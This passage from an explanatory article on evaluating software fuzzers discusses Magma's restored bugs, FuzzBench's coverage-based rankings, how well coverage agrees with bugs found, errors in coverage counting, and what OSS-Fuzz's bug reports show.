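| AFL++ | 15 seconds | Never | Never |
| AFLFast | 10 seconds | Never | Never |
| FairFuzz | 10 seconds | Never | Never |

SymCC-AFL adds symbolic execution to AFL, and its solver can calculate the required width. Honggfuzz monitors the program's string comparisons, so it gets partial credit for each correct letter of the section's name. (The paper's text leaves MOPT-AFL out of the list of fuzzers that triggered the division bug, but its table of timings includes it.)

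Dividing by zero normally crashes a program, so a fuzzer that triggers this bug will also detect it. A third libpng bug, in which two records of the size of an image's colour palette can differ, causes no crash, and no standard sanitizer checks for it. The fuzzers triggered it within 24 seconds on average, but in normal use they would have reported nothing. A plain bug count would record this as a miss, just as if the fuzzers had never triggered the bug. The three stages show whether a fuzzer needs better exploration, better inputs or a better way of recognising failures.

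A triggered bug may also fail to crash because the canary's condition is too broad. HexHive explains that the conditions come from the developers' fixes, which often reject more inputs than the ones that cause a crash. Later changes to the code can also prevent the crash. HexHive argues that triggering such a bug still requires an input that meets complex conditions. That is a fair defence if the aim is to compare how well fuzzers search, but some triggered bugs may no longer be vulnerabilities.

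### The original experiment

Hazimeh and colleagues ran the seven fuzzers in the table on all seven projects. They gave each fuzzer ten 24-hour trials and ten week-long trials, using over 200,000 CPU hours. In these runs, a canary crashed the program as soon as its condition was true, so the results measure whether fuzzers reached and triggered bugs, not whether they detected them.

Within 24 hours, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37. The fuzzers executed the faulty code for the other 31 bugs they reached without triggering them, which shows that executing code is not enough to test it.

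Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL, a version of AFL that adjusts how often it uses each kind of mutation, did significantly better than the rest on three of the seven projects. Honggfuzz was also best on libpng, and AFL++ was best on the image library libtiff. AFL, AFLFast, AFL++ and SymCC-AFL were otherwise hard to tell apart. FairFuzz did significantly worse on three projects, including the XML library libxml2, although its developers had reported that it reached the highest coverage on one of libxml2's tools.

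MOPT-AFL became the most successful fuzzer in the week-long trials because, after the first day, it triggered 11 further bugs that Honggfuzz never found. Overall, though, running the fuzzers seven times as long added few bugs. The timings list 49 triggered bugs after a week, compared with 43 after a day.

Some of Honggfuzz's early success was due to speed. It executed at least three times as many inputs per second as the AFL-based fuzzers, partly because it can test many inputs without restarting the program. The fuzz target mattered too. Every fuzzer triggered one of Magma's libtiff bugs faster through a purpose-built fuzz target than through tiffcp, a general tool for copying images.

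The best evidence that Magma improves on planted bugs comes from running the same seven fuzzers on LAVA-M. On `who`, AFL++ triggered 819 bugs over ten trials and Honggfuzz triggered 750, while none of the other five triggered more than one. That result would make AFL++ look hundreds of times better than AFL, but on Magma the two were about equal on most projects. Help with magic values still helps fuzzers find bugs in Magma, as the eXIf bug shows, but it doesn't determine the whole result.

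*UNIFUZZ*, a benchmark from the same period by Li, Ji and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about rankings by a different method. It used 20 real programs, in versions that earlier fuzzing papers had used, and left their code unmodified. It compared eight fuzzers on the number of bugs found, how serious or rare the bugs were, speed, stability between trials, coverage and use of computing resources. None of the eight was best on all 20 programs, contrary to what the fuzzers' own papers suggest.

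UNIFUZZ covers more programs than Magma, but nobody knows how many bugs those programs contain. Li and colleagues used the output of tools such as AddressSanitizer to sort crashes into bugs, which has the same problems as stack hashing. They found that even a small change in the crash-analysis tools could significantly change a fuzzer's assessment. For some bugs, the Fuzzer Test Suite's script checked only whether the program had executed a certain line. By that rule, all seven fuzzers would have "found" the libpng division bug within 15 seconds.

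### Restored bugs go stale

Magma grew to nine projects and 138 bugs in 2021. The projects kept changing, and its maintainers later found that 57 of the 138 bugs could no longer be put back as they were. In a retrospective on the benchmark, Hazimeh and colleagues describe how they updated all nine projects for version 1.3, released in 2025, repaired most of the broken patches and retired 11 bugs, leaving 127.

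They tested the new version in 24-hour campaigns with three fuzzers, which together reached 77 bugs and triggered 43:

| Fuzzer | Bugs triggered, out of 127 |
| --- | --- |
| AFL++ | 40 |
| Honggfuzz | 28 |
| libFuzzer | 10 |

AFL++ had been well behind Honggfuzz on several projects in 2020, so this looks like a large reversal. It's hard to say why, because the fuzzers, the projects and the set of bugs had all changed. The retrospective also gives only totals, without the number of trials or a statistical test. The gap between 40 and 10 is probably too large to be luck, but I am less sure about the gap between 40 and 28. Hazimeh and colleagues ran the campaigns mainly to check that the updated bugs still worked. The results of that check are encouraging, since the fuzzers triggered 34% of the bugs carried over from the broken patches, the same share as in the whole benchmark.

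A patch that applies cleanly may still fail to restore the bug. In *Evaluating the maintainability of forward-porting vulnerabilities in fuzzer benchmarks*, Riom, Houy and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 of Magma's vulnerabilities. For each one, they had a public proof-of-concept input that triggered the bug in the original faulty version but not in the fixed one. They reversed the fix in newer versions and tried the input again.

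In versions from around the time of Magma's release, the input triggered 24 of the 32 bugs. In the latest versions, about four years later, it triggered 17, including the libpng division bug. For the other 15, Riom and colleagues looked for later changes that kept the bugs from being triggered and reversed those as well, which revived nine more. They gave up on the remaining six when the changes became too many or too widespread.

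Some of the obstacles were trivial. One libtiff bug failed only because a developer had added `_p` to a variable's name. But more than half of the changes responsible had added or improved input checks, which can reject a dangerous file before it reaches the restored bug. A fuzzer might then lose marks for missing a bug that it could not have triggered.

The failures don't prove that the bugs could no longer be triggered, because Riom and colleagues tried only one input per bug and a different one might have worked. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Forward-Porting Bugs*, a thesis on three open-source libraries, reports much worse results. Only one of its 22 restored vulnerabilities was triggered, and two were reached. Those failures are also weak evidence that the bugs can't be triggered.

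Reversing more of a program's history also causes side effects. Two of the bugs in Lua, a scripting language, can't be restored in the same version because the changes they require conflict. When Riom and colleagues restored both of their libpng bugs, seven of the library's 32 tests failed, and they traced the failures to the division bug. Some failures are expected, since developers often add a test along with a fix to make sure the bug doesn't return. But one of the restored Lua bugs broke most of Lua's tests, and a fuzzer run on that version would no longer be testing normal Lua.

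The study took over a year, and finding one obstructive change could take up to a week. HexHive's figure of under two hours per bug therefore covers inserting a bug, but not proving that it works or maintaining it. HexHive acknowledges that its contributors don't verify bugs beforehand. Making a triggering input by hand is laborious, so they take inputs from public bug reports where they can and otherwise wait for a fuzzer to produce one.

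### What share of the bugs do fuzzers miss?

Unverified bugs make a miss rate hard to calculate. In the original release, only 54 of the 118 bugs had an input known to trigger them. The seven fuzzers together triggered 43 bugs in 24 hours, so they missed 20% of the verified bugs, or 64% of the full list. The true miss rate depends on how many of the other 64 bugs can be triggered, which nobody knew.

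The lower figure almost certainly understates the miss rate, because fuzzers produced most of the triggering inputs. Hazimeh and colleagues accept that this may skew Magma towards bugs that fuzzers can find, but they call it a non-issue because anyone who triggers another bug can add the input and correct the balance. This is a reasonable answer for comparing fuzzers, since a new tool gets credit for a bug that all the others missed. It doesn't correct the miss rate, because a bug that no fuzzer can trigger may stay unverified indefinitely.

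The full list is selective too. HexHive had no fixed criteria for choosing bugs but prioritized recent reports and those marked critical. Magma also contains only bugs that somebody had already found and fixed. The libwebp flaw, for example, could not have been in such a benchmark before it was reported in September 2023. Bugs that nobody has found yet may be harder to find than those in Magma, or of kinds that people seldom look for.

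Magma's bugs are also public, so developers can tune their fuzzers to them, though this should be harder than with LAVA-M because no single trick exposes them all. Hazimeh and colleagues recognised the danger in 2020 and proposed to keep updating the programs and adding new bugs. Version 1.3 updated the programs but left most of the bugs unchanged. The maintainers found 246 new CVEs affecting Magma's projects since 2021, but they seem to have added none of them, because version 1.3 has 127 bugs, exactly the previous 138 minus the 11 they retired. By the time of that version, at least 45 research papers had used Magma.

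## Can code coverage stand in for bugs found?

Counting the bugs that each one finds is a direct way to compare fuzzers, but most programs contain too few bugs for this to work well. Even the Magma benchmark, whose developers put old bugs back into current programs, has only about 15 bugs per project, and fuzzers trigger about a third of them. If one fuzzer triggers five bugs in a program and another triggers four, the difference may well be luck.

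Code coverage is far more plentiful than bugs. SQLite has about 45,000 edges, and fuzzers cover thousands of them in every trial, so a modest difference between two fuzzers is much easier to detect. Coverage is also relevant because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never executes. But executing the code isn't enough to find the bug, as Magma's libpng division bug showed.

Google's benchmark FuzzBench reports both measures but relies mainly on coverage. Its developers give the two reasons above for this and add that most fuzzers depend on sanitizers to detect bugs.

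### How FuzzBench works

Google released FuzzBench in March 2020 as open-source software and as a free service. In their paper *FuzzBench*, Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues (2021) put the cost of one well-run comparison at over $2,000 on Google's cloud. To use the service, researchers wrote about 100 lines of code to connect their fuzzer to FuzzBench and requested an experiment, and Google ran it and published a report.

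The target programs and their fuzz targets come from OSS-Fuzz, so they were prepared by people trying to find bugs in those programs rather than to make a particular fuzzer win. By default, each fuzzer gets 20 trials of 23 hours on each program. The trials are kept under a day because Google then rents out the machines at a fifth of the usual price.

The coverage figures that fuzzers report are hard to compare fairly because fuzzers count different units, and even two counts of edges can differ. AFL, for example, records edges in a table of fixed size, so two edges can share a slot and count as one. Using one fuzzer's measure for all of them would favour that fuzzer, because it chose its inputs by that measure. FuzzBench therefore copies each fuzzer's saved inputs every 15 minutes and runs them on a separate build of the program. This build uses the Clang compiler's coverage tool, which no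 fuzzer uses to guide its search.

By 2025, the free service was no longer giving Zhang, Malmain and colleagues coverage reports. But the software still runs on other machines, and Holl, Weiß and Borgolte used it on their own servers for a 2026 workshop paper, *The Things That Count*.

### Eleven fuzzers on 22 programs

In their main experiment, Metzman and colleagues compared 11 fuzzers on 22 programs, using 111,320 CPU hours, or nearly 13 years on one core. They present the overall result in a *critical difference diagram*, a chart that machine-learning researchers use to compare algorithms on many datasets.

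To make the diagram, FuzzBench ranks the fuzzers on each program by their median coverage, then averages each fuzzer's ranks over all the programs. The diagram shows the fuzzers along a line according to their average rank, and a thick bar joins any that are not significantly different. Two tests decide where the bars go. The Friedman test checks whether the ranks differ by more than chance across the whole group. The Nemenyi test then gives the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant, called the critical difference. The usual formula is

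critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

where k is the number of fuzzers, N is the number of programs and q is a constant that grows slowly with k. For 11 fuzzers and 22 programs, the square root happens to be exactly 1 and q is about 3.2 at the 5% level. Two fuzzers must therefore be about 3.2 places apart on average.

AFL++ came first, with an average rank of 3.68. MOpt-AFL came seventh with 5.98, only 2.3 places behind, so a single bar joins the top seven. The bar means only that the experiment couldn't separate these fuzzers, not that they are equally good. AFL++ was significantly better than the last four fuzzers, including AFLFast, which came last. But MOpt-AFL was just 2.3 places ahead of AFLFast, so the experiment couldn't separate those two either.

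Average ranks don't reflect the size of each win. FuzzBench also scores each fuzzer on each program by its median coverage as a percentage of the best fuzzer's. By average score, Honggfuzz came first with 97.8 and AFL++ second with 96.5, so Honggfuzz probably tended to lose by small margins.

Metzman and colleagues repeated the whole experiment twice. AFL++ had the best average rank both times, but Eclipser replaced Honggfuzz in second place. Average ranks over 22 programs are much steadier than rankings on single programs. Zhang, Malmain and colleagues found that single-program rankings changed from one experiment to the next.

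The fuzzers also covered nearly the same code. Of the roughly 2.2 million regions (stretches of code that execute together) that any fuzzer covered, only 0.16% were covered by just one. Entropic, a newer version of libFuzzer that chooses its inputs differently, covered 10,964 regions that libFuzzer missed, while libFuzzer covered only 446 that Entropic missed. The system behind OSS-Fuzz had been running both in the hope that variety would help, but running libFuzzer as well as Entropic added almost no coverage.

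### The effect of the seeds

The table gives average ranks from the main experiment and three variations. The first variation lasted a week, and the second removed all seeds. The third used the *saturated* corpora from OSS-Fuzz, which are inputs collected over years of fuzzing. It is hard to find new coverage beyond what these inputs already reach.

| Fuzzer | Main experiment | One week | No seeds | Saturated corpora |
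| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AFL++ | 3.68 | 3.93 | 3.70 | 4.10 |
| Honggfuzz | 4.45 | 5.05 | 3.23 | 5.98 |
| Entropic | 4.50 | 3.84 | 2.43 | 5.60 |
| Eclipser | 4.77 | 4.09 | 5.48 | 4.88 |
| AFL | 4.82 | 5.34 | 7.30 | 4.78 |
| AFLSmart | 5.34 | 4.80 | 7.43 | 4.88 |
| MOpt-AFL | 5.98 | 6.32 | 7.64 | 5.72 |
| libFuzzer | 7.86 | 7.89 | 4.61 | 7.00 |
| FairFuzz | 8.00 | 9.05 | 7.70 | 8.70 |
| laf-intel | 8.27 | 6.91 | 7.05 | 7.68 |
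| AFLFast | 8.32 | 8.80 | 9.43 | 6.70 |

Running the fuzzers for a week changed the ranking only modestly. Removing the seeds changed it much more, moving libFuzzer up from eighth place to fourth and AFL down from fifth to seventh. On six of the programs, AFL and its close relatives barely progressed without seeds. Metzman and colleagues attribute this to places where the programs compare input with fixed values, which a good seed file already matches. AFL++, Honggfuzz, Entropic and libFuzzer monitor these comparisons and reuse the values, while AFL has to guess them. Consistent with this explanation, AFL++ made no progress on libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, until its developers switched on cmplog, the feature that monitors comparisons.

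The differences between fuzzers nearly disappeared when they started from saturated corpora. In the main experiment, the worst fuzzer covered 85.86% as much code as the best one on the average program. Starting from the OSS-Fuzz corpora, the worst covered 97.11% as much. These percentages include code that the seeds already cover, so fuzzers starting from saturated corpora would score close together even if one found twice as much new code as another. But all the fuzzers added very little new code, and they performed almost identically on most programs.

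OSS-Fuzz normally starts from a saturated corpus, so a fuzzer's lead in the default experiment may mostly show how quickly it reaches code that a long-running project covered years ago. A test that starts from a saturated corpus may instead favor fuzzers that OSS-Fuzz has never used. AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz produced the corpora, so they had already found most of what they find easily, while other fuzzers might still have some easy discoveries left. Metzman and colleagues advise against using a saturated corpus for a first evaluation but consider a good result on one quite useful.

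### Why FuzzBench and Magma disagreed

On Magma in 2020, MOpt-AFL was one of the two best fuzzers and AFL++ was about as good as AFL. FuzzBench put AFL++ first and MOpt-AFL slightly behind AFL. Metzman and colleagues got the same result on FuzzBench when they counted bugs, as Magma does, instead of measuring coverage, so something other than the measure must explain why the two benchmarks disagree.

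Command-line options probably account for much of it. By default, AFL started on an input with "deterministic" steps, such as flipping every bit in order, before trying random changes. These steps can take days, and any benefit comes later. FuzzBench ran AFL and its relatives with the option `-d`, which skips them, and in a direct comparison AFL did significantly better with this option. MOpt-AFL has its own mode that avoids most of the deterministic work, and it beat AFL only when AFL had to do the deterministic steps.

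The cmplog feature is a second likely cause. Magma's developers ran AFL++ without it, but it was on in FuzzBench. Enabling it improved AFL++ relative to MOpt-AFL. The two teams also used slightly different versions of the fuzzers. Metzman and colleagues didn't rerun Magma with their own settings, so they haven't shown that these differences explain the whole disagreement.

They argue that `-d`, which skips AFL's deterministic steps, is the fairer setting because most real use of AFL skips them too. OSS-Fuzz skipped them in nearly all its runs, and when several copies of AFL work together, only one performs them. A researcher who runs AFL with its defaults for 24 hours therefore makes it spend time on steps that users rarely run, and almost any modification that avoids them will look like an improvement. AFL++ has since turned the deterministic steps off by default.

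### Strong correlation, moderate agreement

FuzzBench's bug count made it possible to test whether coverage can stand in for bugs found. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, with 20 trials of 23 hours each. They chose program versions known to contain unusually many bugs. Even so, in seven of the programs at most two fuzzers found any bugs, which gives some idea of how sparse bugs are.

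The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports. An automatic tool sorted them into 409 groups by crash type and top three stack frames, and two software engineers then reduced these by hand to 235 bugs. The automatic count was therefore too high by about three quarters. That error is much smaller than the one from three-frame hashes on cxxfilt, but still enough to change a close ranking.

Böhme and colleagues found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found, averaging 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This seems to conflict with their other finding, that when they ranked the fuzzers on each program by coverage and by bugs, the two rankings agreed only moderately, at 0.50.

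A made-up example shows how both can be true. Each cell gives the branches covered and bugs found so far:

| Fuzzer | 1 hour | 6 hours | 23 hours | Final rank by coverage | Final rank by bugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5,000 and 1 | 5,600 and 2 | 6,000 and 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4,800 and 2 | 5,300 and 4 | 5,700 and 6 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4,500 and 0 | 4,900 and 1 | 5,200 and 3 | 3 | 3 |

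In every row, coverage and bugs rise together, so the correlation within each fuzzer's run is perfect. In the last two columns, however, A and B change places. Spearman's formula measures how well two rankings agree:

agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is 3 and the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the agreement is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. A researcher who chose the fuzzer with the best coverage would pick A, although B found more bugs.

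The correlation of 0.91 is also weaker evidence than it seems. Böhme and colleagues calculated it over the course of each run, and neither coverage nor the number of bugs found can fall during a run. Totals that only rise tend to correlate, even if they have little to do with each other. Hours elapsed would also correlate with bugs found, but would not show which fuzzer is better. Benchmarks are used to rank fuzzers, so agreement between the coverage and bug rankings matters more than this correlation.

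Some of the disagreement comes from fuzzers that are nearly tied, so Böhme and colleagues also compared pairs of fuzzers only on programs where the pair differed significantly in both coverage and bugs found. The fuzzer with better coverage was still worse at finding bugs on 11% of these programs. With a very strict significance threshold of 0.0001 for both measures, this fell to 4%. But a researcher who has measured only coverage can't check whether the difference in bugs is significant. When only the coverage difference had to meet the strict threshold, the fuzzer with better coverage was worse at finding bugs on 18% of programs.

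Longer runs didn't improve the agreement. One likely reason is that in the first 15 minutes fuzzers cover most of the code they will ever reach, but they keep finding bugs in it for hours. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half the bugs appeared in the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%. Adding trials improved the agreement up to about 20 trials, but made little difference after that.

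They recommend reporting both coverage and bugs, on at least ten programs. With only five programs, the measured agreement between coverage and bugs ranged from negligible to very strong, depending on which five they drew. They also advise against AFL's count of "paths", which many papers had used to measure coverage. This count agreed with bugs less well than branch coverage did.

### What makes a fuzzer rank higher?

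If the choice of programs matters that much, it would help to know which features of a program favour one fuzzer over another. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) tested AFL, AFL++, libFuzzer and Entropic on 11 FuzzBench programs, with 24 trials of a day each. For each trial, they drew a new random seed corpus from the OSS-Fuzz collection and gave it to all four fuzzers. They used regression to estimate how the coverage ranking changed with the seeds and the program.

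Program size had the largest effect. Going from the smallest of the 11 programs to the largest raised AFL++'s rank by about one place and lowered libFuzzer's by about one, a large change when only four fuzzers are ranked. Seeds that already covered a lot of code helped AFL and hurt libFuzzer. Entropic's rank hardly depended on any of the properties. A benchmark with mostly small programs would therefore favor libFuzzer, even unintentionally.

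The effects varied between programs, though. Seeds with more coverage improved AFL++'s performance relative to Entropic on a JPEG library but worsened it on libpcap. The evidence about program size is weaker than the evidence about seeds, because Wolff and colleagues assigned the seeds at random, while large programs differ from small ones in many other ways that could explain the effect.

Even the origin of the seeds can reverse a result. On a colour-management library, Wolff and colleagues first used seeds that libFuzzer had generated in earlier runs, and a random AFL trial had an 85% chance of beating a random libFuzzer trial. When they used seeds that AFL had generated, the chance fell below 1%, and Entropic replaced AFL++ as the best fuzzer. This is probably because a fuzzer has less left to find when it starts from its own earlier discoveries. Metzman and colleagues suspected the same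 bias in their saturated corpora, but here it was large enough to reverse the ranking.

Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury revised the paper in 2025 under the title *Fuzzing*, adding experiments that change one property and keep the rest the same. In one, according to Wolff's published data, they slowed programs by inserting delays. Miao, Kummita and colleagues, in *Program Feature-Based Benchmarking for Fuzz Testing*, go further and generate artificial programs whose features a researcher can adjust. Artificial programs make cause and effect clearer but are less like the software people actually fuzz.

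In the two years before the 2022 paper, developers ran more than 100 FuzzBench experiments on AFL++, and some people in the field suspected that they were tuning it to the benchmark. Metzman and colleagues had chosen 22 varied programs partly to prevent this, reasoning that a fuzzer tuned to all of them would probably be good in general. Varied programs give less protection against tuning to the seeds, which are the same in every experiment. *Green Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2023) warns that fixed seeds may encourage developers to tune their fuzzers to them, and proposes using varied seeds instead.

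### Are bug rankings any more reliable?

Böhme and colleagues treated the bug ranking as the truth and measured how well coverage matched it. They confirmed that coverage rankings were repeatable but did not run the same check on bug rankings. If bug rankings are erratic, even a good measure could not agree with them strongly. *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), by Madadi, Lee and colleagues, examined this possibility. Marcel Böhme co-authored this study and the two from 2022, so the three are not fully independent.

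They borrowed a method that psychologists use to check questionnaires, called *split-half reliability*. If all the questions measure the same trait, a person's score on one half should predict the score on the other half. For fuzzers, the steps are:

1. Divide the programs at random into two equal halves.
2. Rank the fuzzers on each half by their average rank over its programs.
3. Measure the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's formula.
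4. Repeat for up to 10,000 different divisions and take the average.

To test whether coverage can substitute for bugs found, Madadi and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by coverage on one half and by bugs on the other. They used the 2022 data for nine fuzzers on 16 FuzzBench programs and did their own runs of eight fuzzers on 18 Magma fuzz targets, again with 20 trials of 23 hours.

| Rankings compared | FuzzBench | Magma |
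| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage on one half, coverage on the other | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs on one half, bugs on the other | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage on one half, bugs on the other | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage was a better predictor than bug counts of which fuzzers would find the most bugs in a new set of programs. On Magma, the two predicted about equally well, so the evidence that coverage is better comes from one dataset.

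The last row is the important evidence, because it shows that coverage predicts something people care about. High reliability alone would not make coverage a good measure. Ranking fuzzers alphabetically would score a perfect 1 in the first row, because the order never changes.

The figures in the table are for half of each benchmark. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard adjustment, estimates the reliability of the whole benchmark as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the reliability of a half. For bugs, this gives 0.54 on FuzzBench and 0.75 on Magma. The general version of the formula implies that a bug ranking on FuzzBench would need about 72 similar programs to be as reliable as a coverage ranking from eight.

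Magma has the advantage even though its programs have fewer known bugs than the FuzzBench programs, 138 compared with 175. But 49 of the FuzzBench bugs are in one program, a library for reading MATLAB files, while several other programs have only one each. A single bug gives little basis for ranking nine fuzzers. Madadi and colleagues also break ties at random, which adds noise wherever several fuzzers find the same bugs.

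Noise can explain much of why the agreement reported in 2022 was only moderate. Statisticians estimate how well two noisy measures would agree without the noise by dividing their observed agreement by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This gives 0.61/√(0.78 × 0.60), or about 0.89, for Magma and 1.13 for FuzzBench. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the method is only a rough guide with so few fuzzers and programs. Still, neither figure suggests that coverage and bugs found would rank these fuzzers very differently if the results were averaged over enough programs.

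However, "noise" here includes real differences between programs. Madadi and colleagues found that a fuzzer could do very well on one program and badly on another, and more trials would not change that. On FuzzBench, the agreement between fuzzer rankings on different programs was only 0.07 when ranked by bugs and 0.31 when ranked by coverage. A general ranking by bugs is therefore little help in choosing a fuzzer for a particular program, and one by coverage is only somewhat more useful.

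Ranking fuzzers by coverage also takes much less running time and fewer programs than ranking them by bugs found. On FuzzBench, the coverage ranking after one hour agreed with the final ranking at 0.9 or above, while the bug ranking took 21 hours to get that close. Six of the 16 programs were enough to reproduce the full coverage ranking equally well, compared with 13 for bugs. Such short runs depend on averaging over programs, so they are unreliable on a single program, where the leading fuzzer can easily change after the first few hours.

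All three studies compared fuzzers that search for new coverage in broadly similar ways. Their results may not apply to a technique for triggering bugs in code that other fuzzers already cover, or to one that detects more failures, such as a new sanitizer. Researchers testing such techniques would have to count bugs, even if the counts are noisy.

### Errors in the coverage count

Coverage can stand in for bugs found only if the tools count it correctly. Holl and colleagues began to doubt that they do when a FuzzBench report showed one branch in SQLite executing about 18 quintillion times. To save work, Clang's coverage tool counts how often the program evaluates a condition and how often the condition is true, then subtracts to find how often it is false. SQLite had run the same code in several threads at once and the tool had missed an increment, so it subtracted 1,535 from 1,534. The counter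 can't hold negative numbers, so −1 became the largest number it can hold. FuzzBench can therefore credit a fuzzer with a branch that it never executed.

Holl and colleagues found a different problem in HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display. Its fuzz target makes some memory requests fail on purpose, to test the error handling. A pseudo-random sequence determines which requests fail, and it continues from one input to the next, so the code an input executes depends on the inputs before it. FuzzBench replays saved inputs in order of size, which is rarely the order the fuzzer ran them in. When they restarted the program for each input, the same saved inputs from the same trials gave quite different coverage.

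Crashes can also distort the coverage count. Clang's coverage tool normally saves its data only when a program exits cleanly, so code executed just before a crash would not be counted. FuzzBench corrects for this, but OSS-Fuzz's own coverage reports do not. On Bloaty, removing the correction barely lowered Honggfuzz's measured coverage, because Honggfuzz had saved only two crashing inputs in ten trials. It lowered coverage much more for LibAFL, a toolkit for building fuzzers, because LibAFL had saved 409.

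One of the counting rules affected a ranking. In C++, a programmer can write a function once as a template, and the compiler makes a separate copy for each type of data it is used with. FuzzBench reports roughly the coverage of the largest copy and ignores the rest. Under this rule, LibAFL led AFL++ on HarfBuzz by 1.4% (11,073 branches to 10,920). When Holl and colleagues counted every copy, LibAFL lost that advantage and AFL++ came first, but its median lead was only one and a half branches out of about 21,000, so the two were practically tied.

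These results are preliminary. They cover three of FuzzBench's 23 current programs and were published with a plan for testing the rest. Holl and colleagues still consider FuzzBench the right approach. On HarfBuzz, Honggfuzz trailed AFL++ by about 16% under either rule for counting templates. This kind of error can't explain a gap that large, but a lead of one or two per cent on a single program may depend on how the tool counts.

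## What does OSS-Fuzz's record in use show?

A benchmark experiment usually lasts about a day and uses programs fixed at one version. OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that supplied FuzzBench's programs, has fuzzed open-source projects since December 2016 as their developers change the code. It is free for the projects. Its bug reports eventually become public, and they show what fuzzers find in ordinary use and how developers respond.

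Each project's developers write its fuzz targets and build instructions. OSS-Fuzz rebuilds the project once a day by default, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers on many machines, then runs the fuzz targets with libFuzzer, AFL++ and Honggfuzz, using sanitizers to detect errors.

### One bug from crash to publication

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe how ClusterFuzz handles a crash. Their example is report number 20000, about a bug in binutils:

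1. libFuzzer was running a fuzz target called `fuzz_disassemble` when a sanitizer detected an integer overflow, meaning that a result was too large for the program to store.
2. ClusterFuzz checked whether the failure duplicated a known bug. It compares failures by their type and a signature taken from the call stack.
3. It cut the input down to a smaller one that still triggered the bug.
4. It searched for the change that introduced the bug by *bisection*. This means testing a version halfway through the project's history, then halfway through whichever half contains the change, and so on. The search narrowed the change to two days, 17 to 19 December 2019.
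5. On 10 January 2020 it filed a report, with the input attached, that only the project's members could see.
6. ClusterFuzz reruns such inputs regularly on new builds. About 27 hours after the report, it confirmed that this one no longer triggered the bug.
7. The report became public on 10 February. Google publishes reports 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

Steps 2 and 6 both affect the statistics. Stack signatures can split one bug into several reports. "Fixed" means only that one input no longer causes a failure, which can also happen if developers remove the feature or change the code for another reason.

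Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* on 29 July that Google's OSS-Fuzz would attach patches written by CodeMender, Google DeepMind's AI agent for code security, to eligible reports of memory errors in C and C++ projects. The system tests that each patch stops the crash without breaking other functions, and for now Google engineers also review it. Projects can opt out. Fix times from before and after this change will be hard to compare, because the later ones will partly depend on how good CodeMender is.

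### Counting the bugs

Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page gives the latest official totals, from May 2025, as over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs identified and fixed across 1,000 projects. A 2026 copy of the page has the same figures. In May 2017, Chang, Arya and colleagues reported 47 projects and just over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities, in *OSS-Fuzz*.

The number of projects is rounded down a long way, since *Raise or Check?* counted 1,320 in August 2025. The other two totals count reports in the issue tracker. In an August 2023 copy of the project's page, kept by Ecosyste.ms, they link to tracker searches that leave out duplicates and reports marked "won't fix". The tracker classes each report as either a bug or a vulnerability, so the two totals probably don't overlap. If they don't, 21% of the reports are vulnerabilities. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers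 and Meneely, 2023) gives the same share for reports up to March 2022.

OSS-Fuzz applies the vulnerability label automatically, without requiring anyone to show that an attacker could use the bug. Other counts are much lower. OSV's *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source*, a listing that Google maintains, had 3,982 OSS-Fuzz entries in August 2026. Ding and Le Goues found CVEs for only 98 of the 23,907 bugs they studied. That low number probably reflects how rarely anyone requested a CVE more than it reflects the bugs themselves. A maintainer who has already fixed a bug has little to gain from requesting a CVE, whereas researchers publishing a new fuzzer have a reason to collect them.

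### What the fuzzers find

The 23,907 bugs came from 316 projects between May 2016 and October 2020. Ding and Le Goues grouped the commonest kinds by their likely effect:

| Likely effect | Examples | Share of bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program stops or stalls | Timeouts, exhausted memory, null dereferences | 52% |
| The program's logic goes wrong | Integer overflows, failed internal checks | 23% |
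| The program reads memory it shouldn't | Reading past the end of a buffer | 14% |
| The program overwrites memory | Writing past the end of a buffer | 2% |

The last row has the most dangerous bugs, because an attacker who can overwrite memory may be able to run their own code. A total that counts a timeout the same as one of these bugs is a poor measure of security. The mix of bugs also depends on the programming language. Shirai and Nourry (2026) found that vulnerabilities made up a small share of bugs in Rust and Python projects, though those vulnerabilities tended to be more critical.

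For bugs with a confirmed fix, the median time from report to fix was 5.3 days, and 90% of the fixes came within the 90-day deadline. These figures exclude the 22% of bugs that had no confirmed fix when Ding and Le Goues collected the data.

Many of the unfixed bugs were *flaky*, meaning the saved input didn't trigger them reliably. ClusterFuzz ignores most such bugs and reports only those that appear very often. Even so, flaky bugs made up 13% of the total, and 86% of them were unfixed, compared with 12% of the others. Kilian and Ingram say OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero false positive rate. A flaky report may still come from a real bug, but a developer who can't reproduce the bug has little to work with.

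Developers were also slower to fix *fuzz blockers*, bugs that occur so often that the fuzzer rarely reaches the code beyond them. The median time to fix was 12 days, compared with four for other bugs of the same types, even though fixing blockers sooner would help the fuzzer find more bugs.

### Five days or 324?

The studies seem to disagree about how long a bug exists before OSS-Fuzz finds it. Ding and Le Goues report a median of five days, while Keller and colleagues report a median of 324 days from a bug's introduction to its fix. Developers typically responded within two days of a report, so nearly all of the 324 days passed before the bug was found.

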